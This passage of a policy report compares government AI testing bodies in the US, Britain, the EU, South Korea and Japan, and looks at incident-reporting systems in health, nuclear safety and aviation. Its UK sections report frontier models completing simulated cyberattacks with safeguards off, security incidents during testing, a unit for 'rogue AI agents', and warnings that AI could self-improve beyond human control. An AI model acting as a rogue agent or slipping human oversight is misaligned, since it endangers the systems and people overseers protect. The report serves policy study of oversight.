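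The center's work on GLM-5.2 shows what it could have contributed. Tech Times argued that the controls had failed because GLM-5.2, which anyone can download, had matched or approached leading American models in cyber skills. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) gave a more precise comparison, finding the Chinese model's cyber skills similar to those of Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, and its overall capabilities similar to those of OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released in December 2025. GLM-5.2 appeared in mid-June, so it was about four months behind the American models in cyber skills and six months behind overall.

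A four-month lead could be worth protecting with the controls if companies use the time to repair their systems, or it could be too short to justify cutting off customers. Officials need an estimate of the lead to decide, but the center published its own only after Lutnick had cleared Mythos for companies and agencies in late June. The staff may have shared early results privately.

According to Transformer, the technical documents that two developers published with GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities found by the British institute and none found by the American center. This also suggests that the center has weak influence, but it may report flaws privately or in classified form, and both companies had credited it with useful findings in 2025. Transformer also wrote that officials were reportedly planning a "crucial" role for the center in their planned voluntary standards.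 The framework that followed is not public, so outsiders cannot tell whether the center received that role.

### A third name and a new task force

Little can be learned about the center from its second change of name, because President Trump's order of 29 September 2026 on "super intelligence" does not mention the center. According to the text in the Hindustan Times, the order adopts the existing legal definition of artificial intelligence, so for now the new term covers the same technology as the old one. The president's science adviser had 60 days to propose a new definition to put to Congress.

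Agencies acted quickly. NIST last changed its general page on the subject, *Super intelligence* (2017), on the afternoon after the president signed the order. By 16 October the center was issuing guidance under its new name. Its tasks stayed the same, so the renaming mattered less than the changes that other agencies' new powers had already caused.

The Super Intelligence Force affects the center's work more directly. Its remit includes coordinating federal engagement with AI companies, consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations and operators of critical infrastructure. According to the Hindustan Times, it reports to the president and Wiles. The center is still industry's primary point of contact for testing and joint research, but a company with a problem beyond those areas now has good reason to go to the Force, whose leaders can take the matter to the president.

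Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. The other leaders are Federal Trade Commission head Andrew Ferguson, Pentagon chief technology officer Emil Michael, and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. None of them comes from the Commerce Department. Ferguson's presence may make some companies more careful about what they disclose, because his commission can sue them for deceiving consumers.

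The Force adopted its charter at its first official meeting on 15 October, which started a 120-day period for deciding how the government should handle the technology (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). That period ends on 12 February 2027. Clayton and Cairncross will run a working group on the voluntary accord that AI executives signed at the White House, and Michael will build a system for companies to report incidents.

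At the same meeting the Force agreed to ask the president's council of science advisers for a report on AI risks. The report will cover cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and other dual-use applications, and "model control and accountability". The center already tests models for cyber and biological risks, so its staff could supply much of the evidence. If the council relies on their results, the Force could give the center more influence than it had during the dispute over Anthropic.

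Participants in the meeting did not discuss new laws or rules, according to a White House account cited by Stan. The Force may therefore be a temporary group that coordinates agencies without changing their powers. Or it may recommend in February that one of the security agencies become the main contact for developers. The center's mandate could not prevent that, because it is based on a Commerce statement and the Force answers to the president.

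Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal research and advocacy group, told the Associated Press that choosing Clayton and Michael frames decisions about model safety as national security matters that call for secrecy and executive discretion. He thinks this overshadows risks to consumers, privacy and civil rights. Ferguson's role partly addresses the risks to consumers. But the US center's mandate already directs evaluators towards national security, so those other risks had become a much smaller part of its work before the Force existed.

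### Reporting to the White House

In early November the Associated Press reported that the center's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. It cited two former government officials who knew of continuing conversations and spoke anonymously to avoid repercussions for current staff. The AP did not identify the office or say how often staff would report to it.

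Critics fear that the White House could alter or suppress findings to please the technology industry. This is plausible, because in the previous months White House officials had removed a director, ordered a web page taken down and halted a series of reports. But a wish to please industry does not explain all of these actions, since OpenAI wanted a stronger center and the officials who halted the reports wanted security to play a larger part in testing. Political control can therefore also distort findings in ways that do not favour industry.

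Others see an opportunity, because a center close to the president could gain prominence and perhaps money, and other agencies might respond to it faster. The study of New Deal agencies partly supports this view, since bodies close to the president were safer in roughly their first four years. The center was still within that period when it turned three in November 2026. A president's attention can become a liability later, because American agencies face a higher risk of closure when the other party takes the White House.

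The evidence so far favors the critics. They can point to particular reports that did not appear, and the hoped-for money has not arrived. The arrangement is also informal, which leaves little for Congress or a court to examine. A written instruction would show who can direct the staff and whether the staff may refuse to change a finding. A larger request in the president's next budget, or new reports with unwelcome results about American models, would be good evidence for the more hopeful view.

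In the same story, Logan Koepke of Upturn, a nonprofit that works on technology and civil rights, said the purpose of government testing is unclear now that the largest AI companies are encouraged to set up their own evaluation systems and hire outside evaluators. There is still a strong case for government testing, because a company can limit an outside firm's access or end its contract, and such firms usually cannot see the classified information that some tests require. But a developer can also refuse to work with the center, so the center's independence depends partly on companies continuing to want what it offers.

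### Bills in Congress

The most practical proposal for protecting the center is the AI Security and Innovation Act, H.R. 9363. The bill would write the center and its current responsibilities into law, making it harder for a hostile administration to close the center, and would raise its funding to $20 million a year. The House Science Committee considered and amended the bill in the last week of June 2026, according to Transformer.

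Some lawmakers wanted a larger sum, but a House rule barred them from proposing more than a ceiling set by the Appropriations Committee, which was $20 million at the time. Even that amount would not be guaranteed, because a law usually only authorises spending, and Congress then decides each year how much of the authorised money to provide. The Office of Technology Assessment, for example, still has its statute but has had no money for three decades.

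The bill also calls for a study of whether the center needs more powers and money, and whether it should leave NIST, either for another Commerce office or to become a separate agency within the department. Some lawmakers have discussed moving it out of Commerce to the Energy, State or Defense Department. They argue that Commerce's main job is to promote economic growth, which can conflict with a safety office's work. The Energy Department has national security expertise and an agreement with AI companies on supercomputing.

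Moving the center out of NIST would carry risks. NIST has a reputation for careful measurement and does not regulate companies, which makes it easier for developers to hand over unreleased models. A separate agency would also have to defend its own budget. Among the New Deal bodies, independence from a parent organisation began to help only after about five and a half years. For a center with a small staff and no permanent director, a larger budget inside NIST would probably be more useful at first than independence.

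Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, drafted a more ambitious bill, the Great American AI Act, which would authorise $100 million for the center. It would move the center out of NIST but keep it in the Commerce Department, where it would license and oversee private auditors of AI models. Most Democrats objected that a provision overriding state AI laws was too broad, which all but ended the bill's chances of passing in the current Congress. When Transformer wrote about the bill, Obernolte and Trahan had not introduced it but had tried to pass parts of it separately.

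The table shows how far apart the various sums are.

| Yearly amount | What it covers | Standing |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million | The center's regular allocation | Current |
| About $15 million | The allocation plus half of the two-year loan | Current, until the loan runs out |
| $20 million | Funding under H.R. 9363 | Proposed |
| $84 million | The Institute for Progress's estimate of what the center needs | A think tank's estimate |
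| $100 million | Funding under the Great American AI Act | Proposed in a draft |

Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI told Transformer that $20 million would let the center do somewhat more of what it already does. The center would still have about a quarter of the British institute's funding. The bill by itself would not require developers to provide models or the NSA to consider the center's results. It would mainly protect the center's existence and tasks, and that security would make it easier to recruit staff.

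Both proposals were still unresolved after the elections of 3 November 2026. Three weeks later, NIST's page still described the center's role in the terms of the 2025 statement and mentioned no act of Congress. Parts of the Great American AI Act could still return, but time was short, because any bill that has not become law when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 lapses and has to be reintroduced.

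## The British, European and Asian bodies

Neither UK AISI nor the US center has a statutory basis, but UK AISI has gained money and staff while the US center has struggled to keep its own. The European Union wrote strong powers into law before its AI Office had many people who could test a model. South Korea also gave its institute a legal basis, and Japan put its institute inside an existing agency. Comparing the British, European, South Korean and Japanese bodies is a fair test of whether law or expertise does more to get an office access to a developer's new model.

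### How Britain built its institute

Rishi Sunak's Conservative government announced a Foundation Model Taskforce in April 2023, with £100 million in initial funding, and turned it into the AI Safety Institute that November. Ian Hogarth, the technology investor who chairs the institute, said in Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* that its design freed it from much of Westminster's bureaucracy and let it act like "great startups within government".

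That freedom mattered most in hiring. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) reports that the institute pays less than AI companies do but has still attracted top technical people, including university professors and former Google and OpenAI staff. A comparison by Japan's Cabinet Office put the institute at more than 200 staff in September 2025, about 90 of them experts, with a target of 300. The science department, DSIT, reported more than 100 technical staff in its annual report for 2025–26. The chance to examine several competitors' unreleased models, which no company can offer, probably makes up for some of the lost salary.

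DSIT (2025) planned to spend £66 million on the institute in 2025–26 and £60 million in each of the next four years, enough to "maintain current operations". That was a 9 per cent cut followed by a freeze, while models were becoming more expensive to test. Professional Security's *Budget comments* reports that the Chancellor, John Healey, added £120 million in the October 2026 Budget. If the department spreads the new money evenly over the last three years of its plan, the institute will have about £100 million in each of those years.

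The timing suggests that ministers were responding to events. Two days before the government outlined the funding increase, organisations around the world shut down websites because AI models had found critical flaws in PHP, a widely used programming language. The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* linked the increase to security incidents involving OpenAI and Anthropic models during testing.

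### What the institute tests and publishes

By the time of the 2025–26 annual report, the institute had tested more than 30 advanced models and had access agreements with the major developers. To test cyber skills, its staff build simulated computer networks and have a model try to break in. In April 2026 they published results for Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the first model to complete a simulated 32-step attack. It succeeded in three of ten attempts, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*.

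The institute spent five months designing, building and securing a harder test, "Zero Energy", which imitates the network of a company doing sensitive commercial research. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra solved it without human help in just over five hours, the first time the institute used the test, and GPT-6 Astra solved it too, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). The network had no human defenders, and the models ran without the safeguards that normally stop them from helping with attacks, so the result does not mean that either could break into a well-guarded company. But the institute called its findings "a floor, not a ceiling". A test that takes five months to build and is solved on first use is an expensive way to measure progress, and much of the new money may go on replacing such tests.

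The AI Security Institute's work on open-weight models provides a check on the US center's. The institute found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, both Chinese models, had cyber skills similar to those of closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier, down from a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025. The US center's comparison implied a gap of about four months for GLM-5.2, at the low end of the British range. The two offices cooperate and share some tools, so their estimates are not fully independent, but disagreement between them would be more worrying.

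One of those tools is Inspect, the institute's free software for running evaluations. Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that several other national institutes use it, including the American one.

The public learns about the institute's work on unreleased models partly through system cards, the documents developers publish with new models to describe their tests and safeguards. The institute has found dozens of vulnerabilities across all its pre-deployment testing, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri. Credits such as those in the cards for GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable are good evidence that the institute gets real access and finds real problems. However, they don't reliably show what it fails to get fixed, because developers choose what goes in the cards they write.

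### When Washington interrupted access

On 1 September 2026 Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 to approved partners without first letting UK AISI test it. This was the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of a pre-release evaluation, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*.

Politico reported later that month that the Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep their newest models from the institute until US agencies had tested them. According to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*, a senior American official said the White House wanted to secure US systems before companies shared the models with partners, and that this was its policy for every new frontier model. A British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg, in a story Business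 Standard carried as *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. Anthropic said only that Mythos 5.1 was available to a set of American organisations, so it may have had its own reasons for limiting access.

Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, lobbied against the request, according to LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests*. On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed course. The White House and the two companies did not immediately respond to Reuters' questions about the report, according to *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models, Telegraph says* (2026).

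Cavanaugh and Camilleri count 17 days without access, the time between the two newspaper reports. The gap was longer for Anthropic's models, because the institute had already missed Mythos 5.1 on 1 September, and it may have been shorter for OpenAI's. Henry de Zoete, one of the institute's two directors, told a parliamentary committee that his staff had tested GPT-6 Astra before its release, and the December results show that they later received GPT-6.2 Astra.

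A British statute might not have prevented any of this. Parliament could require companies that sell AI models in Britain to let the institute test the models first, but Anthropic was not offering Mythos 5.1 to British customers. A developer given conflicting instructions by London and Washington would also probably obey Washington, which had shown in June that it could use export controls to take a model off the market.

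### Why the British institute has lasted

The institute has now served three prime ministers from two parties. Labour kept it after taking office in July 2024, and Andy Burnham has given it a larger role since becoming prime minister in July 2026. Its survival fits Greasley and Hanretty's finding that a change of party did not raise the risk of closure for British public bodies. De Zoete had advised Sunak on AI.

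Each government also found its own use for the institute. Sunak wanted Britain to lead on AI safety. Labour shifted the institute's focus to security and crime, which are easier to defend in a budget negotiation. Burnham wants Britain to be an "honest broker" in talks on global rules when it leads the G20 group of large economies in 2027, and it would struggle to do that without experts who understand the models.

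Personal links have helped too. The institute works with the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's cyber-defence agency, and the institute's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, is also the prime minister's AI adviser. Transformer reported that a former chief AI officer of GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency that includes the NCSC, became the institute's interim director in September 2025. The institute's findings can therefore reach decision-makers even though no one is legally required to ask for them. But these links depend on particular people, and a new prime minister could immediately choose another adviser.

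The best evidence of influence came on 30 November 2026, when Burnham told a committee of MPs that the world was approaching a dangerous tipping point. He relied on a letter from de Zoete and Burnikell (2026), *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, which his office published the same day. They warned that existing safety techniques had "significant limitations" and that AI was coming closer to improving itself without human involvement, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*.

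Burnham also announced a cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair. The institute is expected to propose international technical standards before the next G20 meeting, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*. Burnham had already called for global principles at the United Nations in September, so the letter may have strengthened a policy he had chosen anyway. There is less evidence that the institute has changed a developer's decision to release a model.

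The institute's access and its funding depend on different support. Developers get free expert testing and a reputation for cooperating. Google DeepMind, which is based in London, has also signed an agreement on joint research. But a British minister who wants to protect the institute's access has to persuade companies and, since September, the White House.

### What a change of government could undo

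The institute is a directorate of the science department (DSIT), so ministers could merge it with another team or give it different work by an internal decision. Its funding is not guaranteed either, because DSIT called its spending figures a guide and reserved the right to move money away from work that does not deliver results. The next general election is due by August 2029, before the last financial year of the spending plan ends. Inspect and the published research would outlast a closure, but the staff would soon find better-paid jobs, and a later government could not easily hire them back.

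A more immediate risk is that new government bodies may take over some of the institute's subjects, as the NSA did with the US center's cyber work. The October Budget provided £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit to investigate and respond to rogue AI agents, £70 million for a centre at the NCSC that looks for vulnerabilities, and £165 million for biosecurity work. These bodies may also become the main users of the institute's work.

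Cavanaugh and Camilleri want the institute to rely less on early access to models. Among other things, they propose that it help set requirements for British firms that test AI systems, and that another body certify those firms. This would give the institute work that the US government could not interrupt. But ministers would have to widen its mandate, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri also warn against overstretching its technical staff.

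On 14 September 2026 Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a comprehensive AI bill and a single regulator. The government's AI update a week earlier had listed no bill on frontier AI. Narayan's statement in October that "we will legislate wherever necessary", reported in Eastern Eye's *Kanishka Narayan calls for stronger UK cyber defences against AI threats*, commits him to very little. Burnham's principles for the G20 include requiring developers to be open about risks, but so far he has only offered companies the institute's help with independent evaluation.

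If ministers created a single regulator, they would have to decide what the institute is for. Merging the two would give the institute legal protection, but companies might be less candid with it than they are with a body that has no powers. If the two stayed separate, the regulator would need the institute's results, and someone would have to determine which of them a company had agreed to share.

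### The AI Office's first months with full powers

The European Commission gained the power to enforce the rules for general-purpose models on 2 August 2026, according to WSGR's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). On 29 August its AI Office sent formal requests for information to more than 30 providers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, according to the trade site Forkast. The questions covered safety and security, copyright, and transparency. The office also opened a channel for complaints and whistleblowers. It imposed no fines in the first 32 days, which is unsurprising because companies had only just received the questions. It is not clear from public reports whether the office has since tested a model under its new powers or ordered a company to change one.

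Those requests carried more weight than a voluntary institute's would have, because a company that gives the EU office a misleading answer can be fined, while one that ignores a letter from the UK institute loses some goodwill. The requests also went to many more companies than have signed agreements with the US center. However, the answers are each company's own account, and the office needs technical staff to check whether they are true.

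The EU AI Office's staff is growing but still small for the job. Before the powers took effect, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, told the European Parliament that the office had more than 140 staff, including over 40 in its AI safety unit. Most of the unit had technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity, according to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. Forkast later put the total at about 165. The safety unit is one of six, and others deal with matters such as robotics, health and innovation policy, according to the European Commission. The think tank Pour Demain recommended at least 160 people by 2030 to supervise general-purpose models alone, Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* reported.

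Money and hiring explain part of the shortage. Transformer's 2025 article on the EU office's hiring compared the office's €46.5 million with the British institute's initial £100 million, and found that at least two of the office's staff had moved to the institute that year. EU jobs come with a secure legal mandate, but that seems to have mattered less to these specialists than other things London could offer.

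When Mythos Preview appeared in April 2026, UK AISI tested it and published results that month, although it had no power to demand access. Anthropic later offered access to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, which supports the Commission department that contains the AI Office. Virkkunen pointed out that from August companies would have to provide access where necessary.

The AI Office is permanent in law but does not yet have the technical capacity to match. The Commission has a reason to build that capacity, because its legal duties remain even if a commissioner loses interest in them. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* described further recruitment as enforcement began. A revision of the AI Act in July 2026 centralised enforcement for general-purpose AI in the office, according to McCann FitzGerald's *AI Act Round-Up*. Even if the office appoints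 outside experts to test a model, it needs its own staff to judge their work.

The AI Office had some influence even before it could fine anyone. In 2025 it published a code of practice explaining how developers could meet their duties under the act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, while Meta refused. The companies knew that enforcement was only a year away, a pressure that a voluntary institute cannot apply.

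### South Korea and Japan

South Korea's institute started inside ETRI, a state electronics research institute. In late 2024 it had eight people on loan from ETRI and planned to reach 18 by January 2025 and about 30 eventually, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Kim Myung-joo, Inaugural Director, "Active International Cooperation"*. Kim, the director, stressed that the institute was not a regulator and would not obstruct Korean companies' expansion abroad. Companies and universities joined a consortium to support its work.

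The amended AI Basic Act that South Korea promulgated in January 2026 still has an article on the institute, according to the Korea Legislation Research Institute's contents list (2026). The Stimson Center's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* judged the country's overall preparations for the act insufficient.

ITIF, a Washington think tank that usually favours light regulation, made a more specific criticism. Its *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025) urged the legislature to authorise the institute to test models already in use, monitor failures and publish its findings. ITIF argued that the state should look at how models perform, because the amount of computing used to train a model is a poor guide to its risk. If the institute needs new authority even for this work, its place in the statute secures little more than a research programme.

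According to the International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*, American companies need to assess whether their products comply with the act before launching them in South Korea. The science minister enforces the act, so a company with limited time will deal with the ministry before the institute. There is little public evidence that the institute regularly receives unreleased foreign models.

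Japan's institute involves much more of the government. Twelve ministries and agencies and five other organisations take part, and the secretariat sits inside the Information-technology Promotion Agency (IPA), according to the Japan AI Safety Institute (2026). This arrangement gives the institute offices, administrators and a wide audience for its guidance, but with so many sponsors, it may have none that will defend its budget.

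Japan's AI Safety Institute had 31 staff, some of whom also held posts at IPA or the research institute RIKEN, and ¥380 million (about $2.5 million) from a supplementary budget, according to Cabinet Office figures. Its director, Akiko Murakami, was also an executive at the insurance group SOMPO. The Cabinet Office acknowledged that the institute was far smaller than its British and American counterparts and called for it to be strengthened.

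In December 2025 a draft Japanese government plan called for the staff to double "immediately", according to Asia News Network's *Japanese government plans to double staff tasked with checking AI safety*. JD Supra's *Post Election Japan* reported that the prime minister has since indicated an eventual staff of around 200, close to Britain's. Such experts are scarce, and Britain took two years, £100 million and unusual freedom in hiring to assemble that many.

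So far the Japanese institute has mainly published guidance, including guides to evaluation and to red teaming, in which testers try to make a system misbehave. In March 2026 it also published a *National Status Report on AI Safety in Japan 2025*. Anthropic signed a memorandum of cooperation with the institute in October 2025, when the company opened its Tokyo office. The announced subject was evaluation methods, with no promise to hand over unreleased models.

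The table applies the four tests of durability to these bodies.

| Body | Existence | Tasks | Means | Influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | Survived a change of party and a renaming | Narrowed in 2025; new neighbours since October 2026 | Large expert staff and more money; access depends on developers and Washington | Strong with the prime minister; some repairs to models |
| AI Office | Could be reorganised, but the Commission must still do the work | Growing | A legal right to access, with few testers for its duties | Providers must answer its questions; effect on models not yet clear |
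| South Korea's institute | Named in law, but the minister may stop operating it | Research and advice | About 30 staff planned in 2024; foreign access unclear | Mostly through the minister |
| Japan's institute | Tied to its host agency | Guidance and coordination | About 30 staff in 2025; large expansion planned | Mostly through published guides |

Offices have so far gained early access to models more through their expertise than through legal powers. Legal powers also cover developers that would rather not be tested, but the AI Office has only just begun to use its own.

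### The international network

These bodies also belong to a network formed in November 2024. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States, according to the AI Security Institute. China and India are not members. The network is not based on a treaty and has no powers over companies. Members use it mainly to compare methods, so that they can interpret each other's test results.

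Members have run joint testing exercises, and Japan has led this work, according to its Cabinet Office. In the first exercise, in late 2024, American, British and Singaporean experts tested Meta's Llama 3.1 on general knowledge, invented answers and performance in several languages. Llama 3.1 was a convenient choice because it is an open-weight model, so no member needed Meta's permission to test it. The exercise could therefore improve everyone's methods without giving smaller members access to unreleased models. Later exercises looked more closely at languages and at AI agents.

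In December 2025 the network met in San Diego and changed its name from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* presented the change as a new focus on long-term priorities. Hersey and Yoo (2025), in *Global AI safety network latest to drop ‘safety’ from name*, placed it in a wider pattern, since the British and American offices had both dropped "safety" from their names earlier that year. The new name describes the joint exercises more accurately, and it also made membership easier to defend in Washington, where "safety" had become an awkward word.

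The United States chaired the network at its founding, and Britain became its coordinator at the San Diego meeting. The handover suggests that the network can continue when its first leader has other priorities. The United States stayed involved, however. Its center hosted the meeting, and NIST wrote that the preliminary consensus on automated evaluations reflected many of the center's efforts.

Changing the coordinator also left the members dependent on American companies. In September 2026, the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold their models from Britain, the network's coordinator. If Washington can interrupt access for the best-equipped foreign institute, the smaller members have little reason to count on access themselves. Their best protection may be the AI Office, the only member with a legal right to demand access to a model, though the AI Act's confidentiality rules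 would limit what it could share with them.

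## Whether these bodies can handle incident reports

A developer that doesn't give government testers access to a new model may still have to report incidents the model causes. Those reports could become the main source of information for an office with little access to models. But a report helps only if it arrives soon enough and reaches someone who can act on it, and governments have struggled with both even in fields where they have decades of experience.

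### Disease outbreaks

The International Health Regulations (IHR), which the World Health Organization (WHO) administers, contain the most complete system of national reporting. Each of the 196 states party to the regulations must have a National IHR Focal Point, an office that WHO can reach at any hour. By 2012 all but one state had set up this office, according to *World Health Organization Perspective on Implementation of International Health Regulations*.

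Suppose a hospital finds a cluster of severe pneumonia cases that its doctors cannot explain. Health officials ask four questions about it. Is the effect on public health serious? Is the event unusual or unexpected? Could it spread abroad? Might other countries restrict travel or trade because of it? If the answer to any two is yes, the government must notify WHO. The text in WHO's *Notification to States Parties of amendments to the International Health Regulations (2005)* (2024) sets out the steps:

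1. The focal point gathers what hospitals, laboratories and other ministries know (Article 4).
2. The government notifies WHO through the focal point within 24 hours of the assessment, then keeps sending case numbers, laboratory results and details of control measures (Article 6).
3. If the government sends nothing, WHO can take up reports from elsewhere, such as a newspaper or a doctor abroad, but must ask the government about them before acting. A country that finds an infected traveller from abroad should also tell WHO, within 24 hours where practicable (Article 9).
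4. The government has 24 hours to answer WHO's questions and share what it knows. If it then declines WHO's offer of help, WHO should inform other countries when the danger is great enough (Article 10).

The regulations call the government's answer "verification", although the government is only confirming facts about its own territory. WHO cannot send investigators without the government's consent. But a government gains less by hiding an outbreak if it knows WHO may hear of it anyway. Reporting early is also less risky because WHO normally keeps a notification from general circulation until the disease spreads or other set conditions apply.

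In late 2019, just before the COVID-19 pandemic, Packer, Halabi and colleagues asked all 196 focal points how well this worked (*A survey of International Health Regulations National Focal Points experiences*, 2021). Their online survey had 56 questions in six languages and drew on 25 earlier interviews. They received 121 responses, 16 of them incomplete.

Almost all the focal points (96 per cent) considered themselves expert enough to discuss an event with WHO. They had more trouble with the rest of their own governments. Only 55 per cent thought that most or all of their colleagues in other relevant ministries knew how and when to contact them, and more than 35 per cent needed clearance from other ministries or agencies before notifying WHO. When asked what affected the timing of their notifications, they named these factors among others:

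- concern about how WHO would use the information (53 per cent)
- confidentiality (45 per cent)
- lack of authority to notify (41 per cent)
- damage to the country's image (40 per cent)
- damage to tourism or trade (33 per cent)

The survey also suggests that late notices are common. The regulations allow 24 hours, but 28 per cent of respondents said they usually took 48 to 72 hours after deciding that an event was notifiable. Another 69 per cent said 24 to 48 hours, so many of them probably missed the deadline too.

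A companion paper, *National focal points and implementation of the International Health Regulations* (Wilson, Halabi and colleagues, 2021), describes how other ministries check a notice's accuracy before clearing it, and how some departments assess the harm that sending it could do. The researchers found no evidence that governments deliberately broke the rules. However, the focal points were describing their own conduct, and an office that had helped to conceal an outbreak would be unlikely to admit it. WHO had also commissioned the study, and 75 focal points did not respond.

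Field epidemiologists, who work closer to the patients, describe other obstacles. In *The barriers and enablers of outbreak reporting in the Asia-Pacific region*, half of those surveyed said a shortage of staff had a high impact on reporting, and 43 per cent said the same of staff not knowing how to report. A focal point can only pass on outbreaks it has been told about. An AI office would likewise depend on a developer's engineers noticing what a model had done and knowing whom to tell.

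The 2024 amendments are meant to fix the problem inside governments by requiring each state to name a National IHR Authority, which coordinates the regulations across ministries. The Authority can be in the same office as the focal point or a separate one. This requirement took effect for most states on 19 September 2025, and WHO (2025) sent governments advice on how to set up the new body. But the amendments do not give focal points the right to notify WHO without clearance. Governments need only adjust their laws "as appropriate", so a health official may still have to wait for the trade ministry's approval.

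Needing clearance could slow AI offices too. In the United States, White House officials have already stopped the center from publishing model assessments. If its staff also needed White House approval to warn another government about a dangerous model, they would face the same delay as the health offices.

### Nuclear accidents

States adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident in September 1986, five months after the Chernobyl disaster, and it entered into force a month later. It now has 136 parties, four of them international organisations, according to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident (Early Notification Convention)*.

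The convention covers accidents that could release dangerous radioactive material across a border. The government concerned must notify the countries at risk "forthwith", directly or through the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Article 7, as reproduced in the Irish Department of Foreign Affairs' *ITS No. 19 of 1991* (1991), requires each party to make known its competent authorities and a point of contact available around the clock.

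These contacts may wait years for an accident that falls under the convention, and for a long time they rarely dealt with one another. They first met in June 2001, almost 15 years after the convention entered into force, according to the IAEA's *Report of the First Meeting of the Competent Authorities* (2001). By then, a phone number agreed in 1986 could easily have stopped working without anyone noticing.

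The most useful feature for AI is the duty to warn the country that may be harmed. Most AI reporting rules require a developer to inform an authority in the place that made the rule, but the people affected may live in another country.

### Aviation's separate channel

In December 1974 the crew of TWA Flight 514 misunderstood air traffic control and hit a mountain while approaching Washington's Dulles airport, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had misunderstood in the same way and narrowly missed the same mountain. The United crew told their company, but no system existed for warning other airlines, according to NASA (2021).

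The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, started a voluntary reporting programme the following spring. It soon gave the job of receiving and analysing reports to NASA, the space agency, which cannot punish pilots. According to the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), this was meant to protect reporters' anonymity and so increase the flow of information.

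A pilot, air traffic controller or mechanic describes a mistake or hazard to NASA, whose analysts may phone for more details. The analysts remove anything that could identify the people involved and return the part of the form with the reporter's name to the reporter as a receipt. NASA destroys the original report. It alerts the FAA and others to urgent hazards without naming anyone.

If the FAA learns of the mistake in another way, it can still find that the pilot broke a rule. But it won't impose a fine or suspend the pilot's licence if the pilot can use the receipt to show that they sent NASA a report within ten days. The mistake must have been inadvertent, and the pilot must have had no other violation in the previous five years. The protection doesn't cover accidents or crimes, and NASA sends reports of these to the authorities with the names still attached.

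The programme averaged about 400 reports a month at first. By 2023 it was receiving 8,841 a month, according to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, and its total had passed two million. It had also issued 7,436 safety alerts, some of which led to small repairs, such as clearer markings on confusing pavement at Los Angeles airport. It is hard to say how many accidents the reports prevented, because aircraft, training and air traffic control improved over the same decades. The figures do show that people will report their own mistakes in large numbers when the recipient can't punish them.

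Giving AI companies the same anonymity would be difficult. Thousands of pilots might have made a particular mistake, but only a few companies train frontier models, so the details of an incident would often identify the company. The FAA's waiver also mainly protects individuals who could lose a licence. An AI engineer is more likely to fear being fired or sued, and would need protection from an employer as well as from the government.

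### Who receives reports about AI

The table sets out the main rules and proposals on AI incidents as of early December 2026.

| Rule | Recipient | Trigger | Deadline | Maximum penalty | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Serious incident involving a model with systemic risk | "Without undue delay" | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | In force; fines possible since August 2026 |
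| EU code of practice | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | The same, sorted by type of harm | 2 to 15 days | None of its own | Voluntary |
| California's SB 53 | Office of Emergency Services | Critical safety incident | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | $1 million per violation | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Office in the Department of Financial Services | Critical safety incident | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Takes effect 1 January 2027 |
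| Super Intelligence Force's demand | Federal government and those affected | Incidents involving a company's models | Immediately | None stated | Statement of October 2026 |
| AI Incident Reporting Act | Secretary of Commerce | Dangerous capability, security breach or safety incident in a designated model | 7 days | $2 million | Bill |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Department of Homeland Security (DHS) | Incident outside structured testing, in a system offered to others | 15 days | $2 million a day; $20 million a day for defying an emergency order | Bill |

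In the EU, a serious incident is one that leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The code of practice gives signatories two days to report disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 days for a death, and 15 days for most other serious harm. Each period starts when the developer learns that its model was involved.

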